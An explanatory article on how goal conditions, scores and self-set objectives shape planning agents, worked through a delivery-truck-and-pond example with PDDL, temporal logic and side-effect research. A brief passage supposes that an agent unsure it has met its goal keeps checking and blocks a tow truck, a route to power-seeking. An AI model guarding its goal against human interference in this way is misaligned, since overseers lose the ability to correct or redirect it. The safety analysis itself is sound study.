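# How goal specification affects behaviour and risk in planning agents that set their own objectives

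## What is a planning agent, and who decides what it aims at?

A planning agent uses a model of its world to predict the results of actions and chooses a course of action based on those predictions. Route finders and chess programs work this way, and robots and newer software agents built on language models do so to varying degrees. In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson of SRI International built STRIPS, a program that worked out sequences of actions from a description of the starting situation, the available actions and the goal. Most formal languages for planning problems descend from its notation.

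A planning agent also needs an objective, because it cannot choose between two routes just by predicting where each one leads. A human can supply the objective, or the agent can set its own.

In one example, a delivery truck is on a grid five cells wide and two deep. The truck is at one end of the top row and the factory is at the other. The middle cell of that row is a pond that animals use.

| Truck | – | Pond | – | Factory |
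|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | – | – |

The truck moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, and leaks oil onto every cell it enters. The direct route takes four moves and crosses the pond, while the detour through the second row takes six and leaves the pond clean. This example simplifies one from *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in which a robot truck on its way to a factory contaminates cells that a beaver and a raccoon need to cross.

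### States, actions, models and plans

A state is a description of the world at one moment, in whatever detail the agent's model records. In the truck example, a state might consist of the cell the truck occupies and whether the pond is clean or oiled. Ten cells and two pond conditions make twenty combinations, one of which (truck on the pond, pond clean) never occurs. An action is something the agent can do that may change the state.

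A model, often called a world model, takes a state and an action and returns the state that should follow. Klassen and colleagues write this as a function δ, where δ(s, a) = s′ means that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The function is undefined for actions that are impossible in a given state, such as driving the truck off the edge of the grid. A plan is a sequence of actions. To predict where a plan leads, the agent applies δ to the starting state and the first action, then to the resulting state and the second action, and so on. If the objective specifies goal states, a plan solves the problem when its last predicted state is one of them.

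In many settings an action has several possible results. A wheel may slip, or another vehicle may block the way. The model then returns a probability for each possible next state, and a fixed list of moves may no longer be enough. The agent needs a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each state it might reach.

The agent finds a plan by searching. It starts from the present state, uses the model to predict the result of each available action, and then does the same from each of those results. From the truck's corner, 35 sequences of four moves stay on the grid, and exactly one of them ends at the factory. There are 259 such sequences of six moves, and four of them reach the factory without touching the pond. The agent doesn't have to try every sequence separately. If it records the states it has already reached, it can drop any sequence that arrives at one of them by a longer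 route, and this small world has only nineteen states.

The number of possible states grows quickly as a model records more facts. If the model recorded oil separately for every cell, the twenty combinations would become 10,240, and a world described by thirty yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible states. Practical planners therefore use estimates, such as the remaining distance to the factory, to decide which predicted futures to extend first.

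A planning agent cannot predict effects that its model leaves out. If the truck's model records only position, the agent could examine every route on the grid and the pond would still look like any other cell. Klassen and colleagues point out that people usually design formal planning models by hand for one task, and that these models often lack the symbols to represent unwanted changes. Adding the pond's condition to the model lets the agent predict that the direct route will oil the pond, but the agent still has no reason to avoid that route unless its objective, or the way it chooses among plans, counts the oil as a drawback.

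Agents usually revise their plans as they act. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting in which the robot can change its plan after each new observation. In the book's example of a four-rotor drone, the map of the surroundings updates about twice a second, the planner produces a new trajectory about ten times a second, and the flight controller corrects the motion about 200 times a second.

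### Learning from reward

Many agents learn through practice what a planner computes from a model. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, observes what happens and receives a numerical reward at each step. Over many attempts, it adjusts its policy to maximise the sum of its rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a planner, which uses a model to work out a temporary solution for the current situation, from a reinforcement learner, which stores a lasting solution meant to cover every state and may or may not have a model. Some systems do both, such as the board-game program AlphaZero, which searches ahead with a model and also learns from the games it plays.

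A planner can query its model in any order, so the truck can try the pond route in its model, go back to the start and try the detour. An agent without a model has to continue from wherever its last action left it, which Moerland and colleagues call irreversible access. If the truck learns about the pond route by driving it, the oil is already in the pond when it finds out. This is one reason engineers train such agents in simulators that they can reset.

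### Planning in text

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a given text, and on its own it produces only text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding ordinary code that prompts the model, runs the tools it calls and feeds the results back to it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code a harness. With it, the system can reason, act and observe in a loop without a human guiding each step.

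*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) shows the loop clearly in four agents, built on a Google model, that play a shared game. The agents never see the screen. Each agent writes a short program, for instance to walk to a certain place and mine all the iron nearby. It then reads a text report of its position, health and inventory, or of the error it ran into, and writes the next program. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds.

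Not all agents of this kind plan, in the sense of predicting before they act. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, find that many language-model agents are still largely reactive: they act on what they observe, with no explicit model of how the environment will respond. Their survey covers a growing body of work on text world models, which take a state and a proposed action and describe in words what would follow, such as the web page a click would open or the output of a command. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), a language model serves as the world model for a game-playing agent. It predicts in writing the next state and immediate reward for a candidate action, and the agent can query it for each possible action and compare the answers. This is the same search the truck performs on its grid, except that written predictions replace δ.

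Sentences are less precise than δ, however, and small errors accumulate. Li and colleagues report that models trained to predict the full next state get single steps right about 99% of the time in structured text environments. If the errors were independent, a hundred-step prediction would be entirely correct only about 37% of the time. Errors accumulate much less when an agent checks the real state of the world every few steps.

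A language model can also write out a complete plan at once. Earlier studies had found such models unreliable even on simple planning tasks, and Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested whether this was still true in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new problems in the planning field's standard formal language and checked every answer with a separate validation program. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best conventional planner solved 234. GPT-3.5, a much older model, had solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when they replaced every meaningful name with a random string, so familiar words explain little of its success. However, it needed far more computing power than the conventional planners, which run on a single processor core, and there is no guarantee that a language model's plan is valid or that it will find a plan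 when one exists. The test also gave the models a full description of the world and an exact goal, and an agent working on somebody's computer may not have either. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that language models cannot plan, so it matters more what they plan for.

### Three sources of an aim

The most direct way to give an agent an aim is for a human to state a goal condition, a logical statement that is either satisfied or not, such as "the truck is at the factory". Another way is to give the agent a score, a number it tries to make as large as possible. Rewards in reinforcement learning are scores, and so are measures of plan quality, which rank whole plans by cost, length or the preferences they meet. The third possibility is that the agent sets its own objective.

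Researchers have long disagreed about whether this last case belongs in the definition of an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, collect seven definitions from computer science. Michael Wooldridge's 1999 definition has agents acting "in order to meet their design objectives", while Stan Franklin and Art Graesser's, from 1997, has a system acting "in pursuit of its own agenda". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat the question as a matter of degree, grading agents by the complexity of the goals they can handle. They reserve the top grade for agents that can also generate their own goal structures without limit and interpret objectives that humans have left vague. None of the four systems they examined received that grade, though a Waymo self-driving car and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools were one grade below. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues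 (2026) observe in *Is this machine playing?* that developers still normally set an agent's objective, but the coding agents in their experiment invented activities when nobody assigned them a task.

Of the three sources, "goal condition" and "score" describe the form of an objective, while "self-set" describes who chose it, so they are not three separate kinds of objective. An agent can set itself an objective of either form. The truck might pick a condition, "be in the bottom left corner", or a score, "enter as many new cells as possible in the next ten moves", and a human could have assigned it either one. While the truck is carrying out one of these objectives, its search is the same whoever chose it. Who chose the objective matters when it needs changing, or when somebody has to judge whether the truck has met it.

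In the truck's world, the three sources lead to different behaviour:

- If a human tells the truck "be at the factory", it may take either route, since both end there, and it has finished when it arrives.
- If the owner pays it per delivery, it shuttles back and forth by the shortest route for as long as the payments last, and crosses the pond on every trip.
- If it has a drive to visit new cells, it heads for whichever cells it has not yet entered, the pond among them, and the factory is just one more cell.

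"Drive" in the last case means the standing criterion an agent uses to pick its own goals, here novelty. The truck chose the bottom left corner as its next destination, but its preference for new cells came from a designer or from training. A self-set goal therefore still depends indirectly on a human decision, though the person who made that decision may have had no particular destination in mind.

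When an agent sets its own goals, the test of success also moves from the environment into the agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function is part of the environment, and the agent only receives the rewards. Researchers call learning agents "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "goal", if they generate their own goals and practise reaching them. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a goal for such an agent as a representation of what to achieve, paired with a function that measures progress towards it. According to *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), an autotelic agent contains both the reward function and the mechanism that selects goals. The agent does not necessarily control the reward function, since a programmer can write it and prevent the agent from changing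 it. In some systems, though, the agent also writes the success test, so a human who wants to know whether it succeeded needs a separate check.

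## What does an agent do with a goal stated as a logical condition?

The simplest goal condition describes how the world should be when the agent finishes. Classical planning, which grew out of STRIPS, studies goals of this kind. It assumes that the agent knows the starting state, that each action has one predictable result, and that nothing changes unless the agent acts.

### Facts, actions and a goal

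A classical planning problem consists of facts that can be true or false, an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. In the STRIPS version, a state is the set of facts that are true in it, and any fact outside the set is false. Each action a has preconditions Pre(a), which must hold before the agent can take it, a list Add(a) of facts it makes true, and a list Del(a) of facts it makes false. The function δ, which predicts the next state, then has an exact form:

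δ(s, a) = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a), if s contains every fact in Pre(a)

An action deletes some facts from the state, adds others and leaves the rest unchanged. The goal is also a set of facts, and a state satisfies the goal if it contains all of them.

Most planners read such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 so that planners could compete on the same problems. In the truck example, the cells of the top row are labelled t1 to t5 and those of the bottom row b1 to b5. The truck starts at t1, the pond is at t3 and the factory is at t5.

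```
(define (domain delivery)
  (:predicates (truck-at ?c) (clean ?c) (next-to ?a ?b))
  (:action move
    :parameters (?from ?to)
    :precondition (and (truck-at ?from) (next-to ?from ?to))
    :effect (and (not (truck-at ?from)) (truck-at ?to)
                 (not (clean ?to)))))

(define (problem reach-factory)
  (:domain delivery)
  (:objects t1 t2 t3 t4 t5 b1 b2 b3 b4 b5)
  (:init (truck-at t1)
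         (clean t1) (clean t2)            ; and the other eight cells
         (next-to t1 t2) (next-to t2 t1)  ; and the other 24 pairs
  )
  (:goal (truck-at t5)))
```

The first part describes how the world works, and the second gives one task. Words with a question mark are variables, so the single action "move" covers every pair of neighbouring cells. Nothing in the file marks t3 as a pond.

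The goal divides all states into those that satisfy it and those that do not. The truck is at the factory in 1,024 of this model's 10,240 states, and all of these count as success, including the half in which the pond is oiled. A planner may therefore return the four-move route across the pond, the six-move detour, or a tour that circles the grid twice before it ends at t5. Most planners look for plans with few actions or low total penalties, but they do so by adding a score to the goal. When actions have uncertain results, a planner may also maximise the probability of reaching the goal, which is another added score.

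A goal of this form also sets a stopping point, because the agent can gain nothing more once the truck is at t5.

Some goals are impossible to achieve. Suppose the owner wants the truck at the factory and the factory cell still clean, which in PDDL is `(and (truck-at t5) (clean t5))`. The truck oils every cell it enters, so no plan can work. A planner that searches exhaustively will check every state the truck can reach, find none that satisfies the goal, and report failure rather than return the plan that comes closest. The owner therefore learns that the request was impossible before the truck has moved.

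### Conditions on the whole journey

The owner can require the pond to be clean at the end by changing the goal to (and (truck-at t5) (clean t3)). The direct route no longer satisfies the goal, so the planner has to find a detour. This works only because nothing in this small world removes oil. The truck in the original example by Klassen and colleagues can clean as many as three cells, so it could drive through the pond, clean it and still satisfy the goal. To keep the truck out of the pond altogether, the goal has to constrain the route as well as the final state.

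Linear temporal logic, or LTL, makes this possible. Its formulas are true or false of a whole sequence of states. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, explain its main operators in these terms:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F x ("finally") | x holds at least once |
| G x ("globally") | x always holds |
| X x ("next") | x holds in the next state |
| x U y ("until") | y eventually holds, and x holds until that point |

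With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", "eventually at the factory and never in the pond" becomes:

F factory ∧ G ¬pond

The last state of a plan is not enough to check this formula, so planners use an automaton. This is a small device that reads the journey one state at a time and remembers only which of a few modes it is in. Here it needs three modes, called waiting, satisfied and broken:

- In waiting, it moves to broken if the truck is in the pond and to satisfied if the truck is at the factory. Otherwise it stays in waiting.
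- In satisfied, it moves to broken if the truck is in the pond. Otherwise it stays in satisfied.
- In broken, it stays in broken whatever happens.

The following table traces the direct route and one of the detours.

| Move | Direct route | Mode | Detour | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | t1 | waiting | t1 | waiting |
| 1 | t2 | waiting | t2 | waiting |
| 2 | t3 (pond) | broken | b2 | waiting |
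| 3 | t4 | broken | b3 | waiting |
| 4 | t5 (factory) | broken | b4 | waiting |
| 5 | | | t4 | waiting |
| 6 | | | t5 (factory) | satisfied |

The planner then searches over pairs of a cell and a mode. With ten cells and three modes there are thirty pairs, and the goal is any pair whose mode is "satisfied". This turns the condition on the whole journey back into a condition on the final state, which an ordinary planner can handle. The planner can also drop any branch as soon as its mode is "broken". However, in the worst case the automaton grows exponentially with the length of the formula.

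LTL formulas normally describe infinite sequences. Under that reading, the formula still applies after the delivery, so a truck that reaches the factory and then drives home across the pond violates it. If the planner only checks the mode at the end of a finite plan, the ban stops applying once the plan is complete. Whoever writes the goal has to decide which reading they intend.

The two halves of the formula state different kinds of goal. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) calls a goal "transient" if the agent can reach it and then set it aside, such as charging a battery to 80%, and "invariant" if the agent must keep to it continuously, such as never colliding with anything. Invariant goals prevent bad outcomes but produce no progress, since a truck can avoid the pond by never leaving t1. Transient goals produce progress but do not prevent harm on the way. Sifakis concludes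 that an agent has to pursue both together.

Many prohibitions can be stated without full temporal logic. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies the case where one plain condition must be false in every state of the plan. Version 3 of PDDL can express this, for instance as (always (not (truck-at t3))). A planner can discard any state in which the condition holds, but this can waste a lot of search. If an agent had to avoid a pond and a one-way lane led only there, every cell of the lane would look acceptable, and the planner would explore all of it before finding that there was no way out. In the paper, the planner learns during the search which states lead inevitably to the forbidden condition. It also uses simplified versions of the problem to recognise when avoiding the condition has become impossible. In a large set of experiments,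 these techniques often did better than either discarding states one at a time or rewriting the problem to remove the condition.

An avoid condition is absolute, so if the only road to the factory crossed the pond, the planner would report failure and the owner would get no delivery. It also protects only what somebody thought to include.

### What the goal leaves out

Klassen and colleagues note in their slides that facts outside a STRIPS goal "can take any value". They give two well-known examples of the harm this can allow. Dario Amodei and colleagues described a robot that breaks a vase because nobody had explicitly told it not to, and Stuart Russell described one that goes to get coffee and kills everyone in its path. Each robot ends in a state that satisfies its goal, so neither has malfunctioned.

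*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* is an attempt to deal with this within classical planning. Its main example, the Canadian wildlife domain, is a fuller version of the truck problem, set on a grid with walls. The beaver and the raccoon cannot enter cells the truck has oiled. The beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, the oil cuts the animals off from all three. If it uses its limited cleaning ability on three cells, the beaver can still reach the tree and the raccoon can still reach the fountain, though by a different path than before.

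Klassen and colleagues define side effects on facts, on goals and on policies:

- A plan has a side effect on a fact if the fact changes and the goal did not ask for the change.
- It has a side effect on another agent's goal if that agent could have reached the goal beforehand and no longer can by any means.
- It has a side effect on another agent's policy if the policy would have reached its goal beforehand and now fails, even if another way of reaching the goal remains.

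Any plan that makes a goal unreachable also defeats every policy that would have reached it, but a plan can defeat a policy while leaving the goal reachable. For example, the truck's clean-up plan makes one of the three animal goals unreachable but defeats two of the three animal policies.

The definition based on facts is the easiest to apply because it needs no information about other agents, but it treats all changes alike. In the PDDL problem above, the direct route changes five facts that the goal leaves out, since the truck is no longer at t1 and four cells are no longer clean. The detour changes seven, so a planner that minimised changed facts would drive through the pond. The definitions based on goals and policies avoid this by considering who the change affects, but somebody has to supply a list of what the other agents might want to do. The items on the list can be weighted. If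 each weight is the probability that a goal comes up next, the plan that obstructs goals with the lowest total weight is least likely to obstruct whoever acts next.

### Turning side effects into costs

Klassen and colleagues rewrite each problem so that side effects carry penalties, and then pass it to an existing planner that looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty.

One method for minimising changed facts adds an action called "end". The planner can take it only when the original goal holds, and it switches off all the ordinary actions. The rewritten goal then requires the plan to record the status of every fact outside the original goal. A zero-cost action can record a fact that still has its initial value, but the only action available for a changed fact has a cost of 1. A lowest-cost plan therefore reaches the original goal with the fewest changed facts.

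For policies, the method uses a list of pairs, each consisting of a goal another agent might have and its plan for reaching it. Starting from the goal, the method works backwards through the plan one action at a time, deriving at each step the facts that must hold for the remaining actions to succeed. If the state the truck leaves behind meets any of these sets of conditions, the other agent can still complete its plan from some point, and the pair adds no penalty. Otherwise, the pair adds a penalty equal to its weight.

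Goals are harder to handle than fixed plans because the planner has to search for a plan that achieves them. Once the truck has reached the factory, a special action saves a copy of the state. The planner then tries to get the beaver to the tree. If it succeeds, it records the goal at no cost, restores the saved state and goes on to the next animal and goal. It can also give up on a goal and add that goal's weight to the plan's cost. In effect, it must solve the truck's problem and everyone else's together. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues prove in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* that all three rewritings are correct, so a lowest-cost plan for the rewritten problem always gives a plan with the fewest side effects of the chosen kind, or the lowest weighted total.

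They tested the methods on the wildlife problem and on three standard competition domains, which they adapted so that several agents shared each world. In those domains, the agents were aircraft carrying passengers, robots painting floor tiles and hoists moving crates. The table shows the published results added up over the ten distinct problems, with every weight set to 1.

| What the planner minimised | Facts changed | Policies blocked (of 52) | Goals blocked (of 27) |
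|---|---|---|---|
| No side effects considered | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Changed facts | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Blocked policies | not reported | 11 | not reported |
| Blocked goals | not reported | not reported | 1 |

Minimising changed facts helped the other agents only a little. In the wildlife problem it reduced the changes from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three animal goals. In one of the floor-painting problems it blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable. Minimising blocked goals removed all of these side effects except one in the wildlife problem, where the truck cannot clean enough cells to save everything.

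These gains made planning slower. Ordinary planning took about half a second per problem, while minimising blocked goals took between 14 and 97 seconds. Irrelevant detail slowed planning further. Giving one crate problem three copies of each object, which didn't change the task, increased the time to find a plan with the fewest changed facts from 7 seconds to 164.

Klassen and colleagues tested only ten problems, and they chose domains in which agents get in each other's way. They are cautious about the sizes of the reductions, which depend on details such as how many actions are irreversible. The method also accounts for only the next goal that somebody pursues after the truck has finished, and it assumes that nobody else acts in the meantime. This assumption hides a problem that Amodei and colleagues had pointed out. When other things are changing, an agent that tries to keep everything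 as it was will resist changes made by people and nature as well as its own. A planner that protects a list of goals may also do more damage to goals that are not on the list. Somebody could also reverse the method to find plans that obstruct others as much as possible.

### When the agent's model comes from data

All of this depends on a model that can represent the side effect, and models written by hand for one task often cannot. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise argue in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that this will change as planners use models learned from data, and that the change will both help and harm safety.

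With learned models, people will leave more out of their goals. Somebody who builds a model of a room by hand has to think about what is in it, and may notice a vase. Somebody who receives a finished model may never think of the vase, or may not know that the model has a term for it. They may also misjudge what a term covers, such as how small an object must be to count as "small". Learned models could also let many more untrained people use planners, and these people would expect a planner to fill in the obvious exceptions as another person would.

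A learned model can help because it may describe far more of the world than one task requires. If it represents whether a vase is broken, a planner can detect that a plan would break it, even if the person who wrote the goal never mentioned vases. The planner can then avoid breaking the vase or ask about it. This works only if the learning method captures effects that are irrelevant to the task, and Klassen and colleagues call for more work on such methods. They also point out that the planning competitions treat every goal as a complete statement of what people want, so the competition problems cannot expose this kind of failure.

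Their argument comes from a 2022 position paper that has no experiments. Language models have since made part of it more concrete, because a text world model can describe a broken vase or an oily pond in ordinary words, without a special symbol for either. But the agent still needs a source for the list of what other agents might want.

### Goals that people and programs write wrongly

A goal can also be misstated when the person setting it knows exactly what they want. Engineers often have a language model translate a request into PDDL and leave the planning to a conventional planner, whose answers are reliable for the problem it receives. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp gave language models finished PDDL problems to solve, which is a different skill from writing them.

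In *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) had four language models, all from the lighter end of their makers' ranges, translate 600 made-up tasks into PDDL2.1, the version of the planning language PDDL that handles durations. Each task had 5 to 100 steps, listed how long every step takes and which steps must come before others, and asked for the fastest schedule. The instructions required the goal to include the completion of every step, so that the planner could not skip any. According to the researchers' checks, 99.5% of the resulting goals were incomplete and 94% of the translations had lost at least one ordering constraint. Only about 5% of the plans were correct. The planner often produced a schedule anyway, because an incomplete problem can still have a solution, and nothing in the output shows that part of the task is missing.

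The 99.5% figure probably overstates how many goals would have let a planner skip work. In the example Zhang and colleagues print, a recipe for chocolate cake, the goal lists all five steps as done under one name. It counts as incomplete because it leaves out the first four steps under a second name, which the ordering constraints use. For ten-step tasks, the checks marked every goal as incomplete, yet 12% of the plans were right. The low accuracy of the plans is harder to dismiss.

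The models had much more trouble writing PDDL than understanding the task. In a follow-up on part of the same data, they only had to list the steps, durations and ordering constraints, and a fixed program turned the list into PDDL. Plan accuracy rose from 0.1% to 79.3%. When the models wrote for a scheduling program called CP-SAT, 94% of the plans were correct and no goal was incomplete. In that format, the model lists the steps and CP-SAT schedules all of them, so there is no separate goal to get wrong.

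People make mistakes with formal goals too. Greenman and colleagues began their study after a talk in which a roboticist introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) with an error that nobody in the audience noticed, although many knew the logic. Over two years they surveyed 90 students, then another 57, then 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and finally 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and in the last three rounds they also judged whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula. The researchers made errors similar to the students'. Translating from English into LTL, as people do when they write goals, caused the most errors.

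One common mistake was to leave out an operator such as G. For the truck, this would give F factory ∧ ¬pond. Without the G, "not in the pond" applies only to the first state, when the truck is still at t1. The direct route satisfies this formula, so a planner would accept it.

Reading a formula back does not reliably catch such errors. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, to check specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. The specifications were in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can set time limits. Each participant judged whether 30 of the 60 specifications were valid, meaning that every plan that met the specification would win the game. If they judged one invalid, they said whether no plan could meet it or some plans that met it could lose. They were right 45% of the time on average. Half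 of the 60 specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50% on average.

Participants approved specifications too readily. They usually recognised valid ones, but they were wrong more often than right about those that allowed a losing plan. Experience with formal methods helped somewhat. Rewriting the formulas as indented English or as decision trees made no significant difference, and neither did the length or complexity of the formula. Participants were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, and those who knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 earlier papers that described formal specifications as understandable to humans, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

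## What changes when the agent maximises a reward or a plan-quality score?

All plans that satisfy a goal condition count as equally good. A score ranks plans, so the truck has a basis for choosing between two routes that both reach the factory. The owner can also make a dirty pond lower a plan's score without ruling out plans that lead to one.

### Costs and preferences

The simplest measure of plan quality is total cost. Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, define the cost of a plan π as the sum of the costs of its actions:

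c(π) = c(a₁) + c(a₂) + … + c(aₙ)

If each move costs 1 and entering the pond costs an extra w, the direct route costs 4 + w and the detour costs 6. A planner that minimises cost sends the truck through the pond if w is below 2 and around it if w is above 2. If the only road crossed the pond, the truck would still make the delivery and incur the penalty.

The owner therefore has to decide how many moves a clean pond is worth, and such comparisons are often awkward. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) discusses a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, because its model leaves out the damage. In the paper's method, the robot learns a penalty for the damage but keeps it separate from the time the task takes. It then reduces the damage as far as it can within a fixed allowance of extra time, called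 the slack. The truck would take the detour with a slack of two moves, but would drive through the pond with a slack of one. Someone still has to choose the slack, but they don't have to convert damage into time.

In PDDL, the author of a problem can add a score, called a metric, to the goal. Version 3 also allows preferences, which are conditions that a plan may violate at a price. If the move action adds 1 to a counter named "moves", these lines set the price of entering the pond at 3:

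```
(:constraints (preference dry-route (always (not (truck-at t3)))))
(:metric minimize (+ (moves) (* 3 (is-violated dry-route))))
```

A metric can only use quantities that the model tracks. *PDDL2.1* (2011), the paper that introduced metrics into PDDL, gives an example in which a car and a truck drive between European cities. The model records their fuel but not the distance they cover, so a planner cannot minimise distance until somebody adds it to the model.

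Planning researchers also use soft goals, which are facts that add value to a plan if they hold at the end. Keyder and Geffner define a plan's utility as the total value of the soft goals it achieves minus its cost. They prove that ordinary goals and action costs can express anything that soft goals can. For each soft goal, they add a compulsory bookkeeping goal and two actions that achieve it. One costs nothing but is available only if the soft goal holds, and the other is available if it does not hold and costs as much as the soft goal was worth. If a clean pond is worth 3, the direct route, which leaves the pond dirty, now costs 4 + 3 = 7, and the detour, which leaves it clean, costs 6 + 0 = 6. The new cost of any plan equals a constant minus its old utility, so the ranking of plans stays the same.

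The conversion also worked well in practice. On 110 converted problems, an ordinary cost-based planner found the best plan nearly 90% of the time, while the best planner designed for soft goals found it about 30% of the time on the original problems.

### Scores without a finishing line

A truck that minimises cost stops at the factory because every further move would worsen its score. It has no such reason to stop if some action always improves the score. *PDDL2.1* describes a planner that tries to maximise the fuel left in a vehicle's tank at the end of the plan. If the model allows refuelling, the planner can add refuelling stops that aren't needed to reach the destination. If the model also sets no limit on the tank, adding another stop always improves the plan, so no best plan exists. Whether a metric has a best plan is undecidable in general, so no program can reliably detect such problems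 in advance.

Reinforcement learning often uses rewards that an agent can keep collecting. Suppose the owner gives the truck a reward of 1 for each delivery it makes within 24 moves, and returns it to the start after each one. The truck can make six deliveries through the pond or four around it. If each crossing has a penalty of p, the pond route earns 6 − 6p and the detour earns 4, so the truck crosses the pond whenever p is less than a third of the reward for a delivery. The owner might have needed only one delivery, but the truck can increase its total reward by making more until time runs out.

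When there is no fixed end, the usual score is the discounted sum of rewards, in which each later reward counts for less. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write it as follows:

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the total finite even if the rewards never stop, but it also affects which route the truck takes. Suppose a single delivery earns 10 on arrival and moves carry no penalty. With γ = 0.9, the delivery is worth 6.56 by the direct route and 5.31 by the detour, so the truck crosses the pond unless the penalty for entering it is above about 1.54. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.20 is enough to keep it out. A designer who chooses γ to make learning easier may unintentionally change how much pollution the truck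 will accept for a quicker delivery.

### When a goal condition becomes a score

The truck in the last section could stop once it reached t5 because classical planning assumes that actions have predictable results and that the agent knows where it is. Without those assumptions, a plan may have only some chance of satisfying the goal, so the agent needs a way to compare the chances of different plans.

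One option is to maximise the probability of success. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) defines this problem, known as MAXPROB, as finding the policy most likely to reach the goal, ignoring all action costs. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) expresses this yes-or-no goal as a score by assigning a cost of −1 to reaching the goal and 0 to every other step. The expected total cost is then minus the probability of success, so minimising it maximises that probability.

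Suppose the pond traps the truck once in every hundred crossings. The direct route then succeeds 99% of the time and the detour always succeeds, so a truck that maximises the probability of success goes around the pond. It would do so even if the detour took a thousand moves, because the number of moves no longer matters.

The agent may also be unsure whether it has already succeeded. Suppose the truck's position sensor is right nine times in ten, and the truck starts out 50% confident that it is at the factory. One reading of "factory" raises the probability to 90%, two raise it to 98.8% and three to 99.9%, but it never reaches 100%. If readings have no downside, the truck always has a reason to take another, because it might reveal a mistake that the truck could still correct. If the goal is to be at the factory at the end of the day, the truck also has a reason to guard against anything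 that might move it, for instance by blocking the road to a tow truck. This is one way a modest goal could lead an agent to seek power.

This argument applies only when the agent has no deadline and faces no penalty for extra effort. If each check carries a penalty, the truck stops checking once the expected benefit of another check is smaller than the penalty. A designer can also set a threshold, such as 99% confidence, which three matching readings would meet. Either remedy adds something to the goal that its author may have thought too obvious to state.

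### What a reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that some tasks cannot be expressed with the kind of reward that reinforcement learning normally uses. This kind, called a Markov reward, depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, not on anything that happened earlier.

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who will maximise whatever reward she writes. Alice can describe her task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of whole courses of events. For each kind of description, they find tasks that no Markov reward captures. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no Markov reward ranks those four above all the others.

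One of their small examples shows why. An agent passes through two states and can take action 1 or action 2 in each. Alice wants it to take a different action in each state, so the acceptable policies are "1 then 2" and "2 then 1". If both policies earn the maximum, the two actions must be equally good in each state. But then "1 then 1" also earns the maximum, although Alice wanted to exclude it.

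Tasks that no reward function can express are common. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. Even with this algorithm, the designer has to know which environment the agent will work in, because a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

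The theorem depends on how much the state records. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that the reward has to use the same description of the state as the environment does, and that one of the counterexamples involves policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. If the state also recorded the direction of the truck's first move, a reward could express "always move in the same direction" by penalising every change of direction. The automaton in the last section added this kind of memory by recording whether the truck had been in the pond. Alice could also use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state, some collection of Markov rewards can characterise that set. The limit therefore applies to a single reward computed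 from a state that keeps no record of the past.

### Learning from a goal in temporal logic

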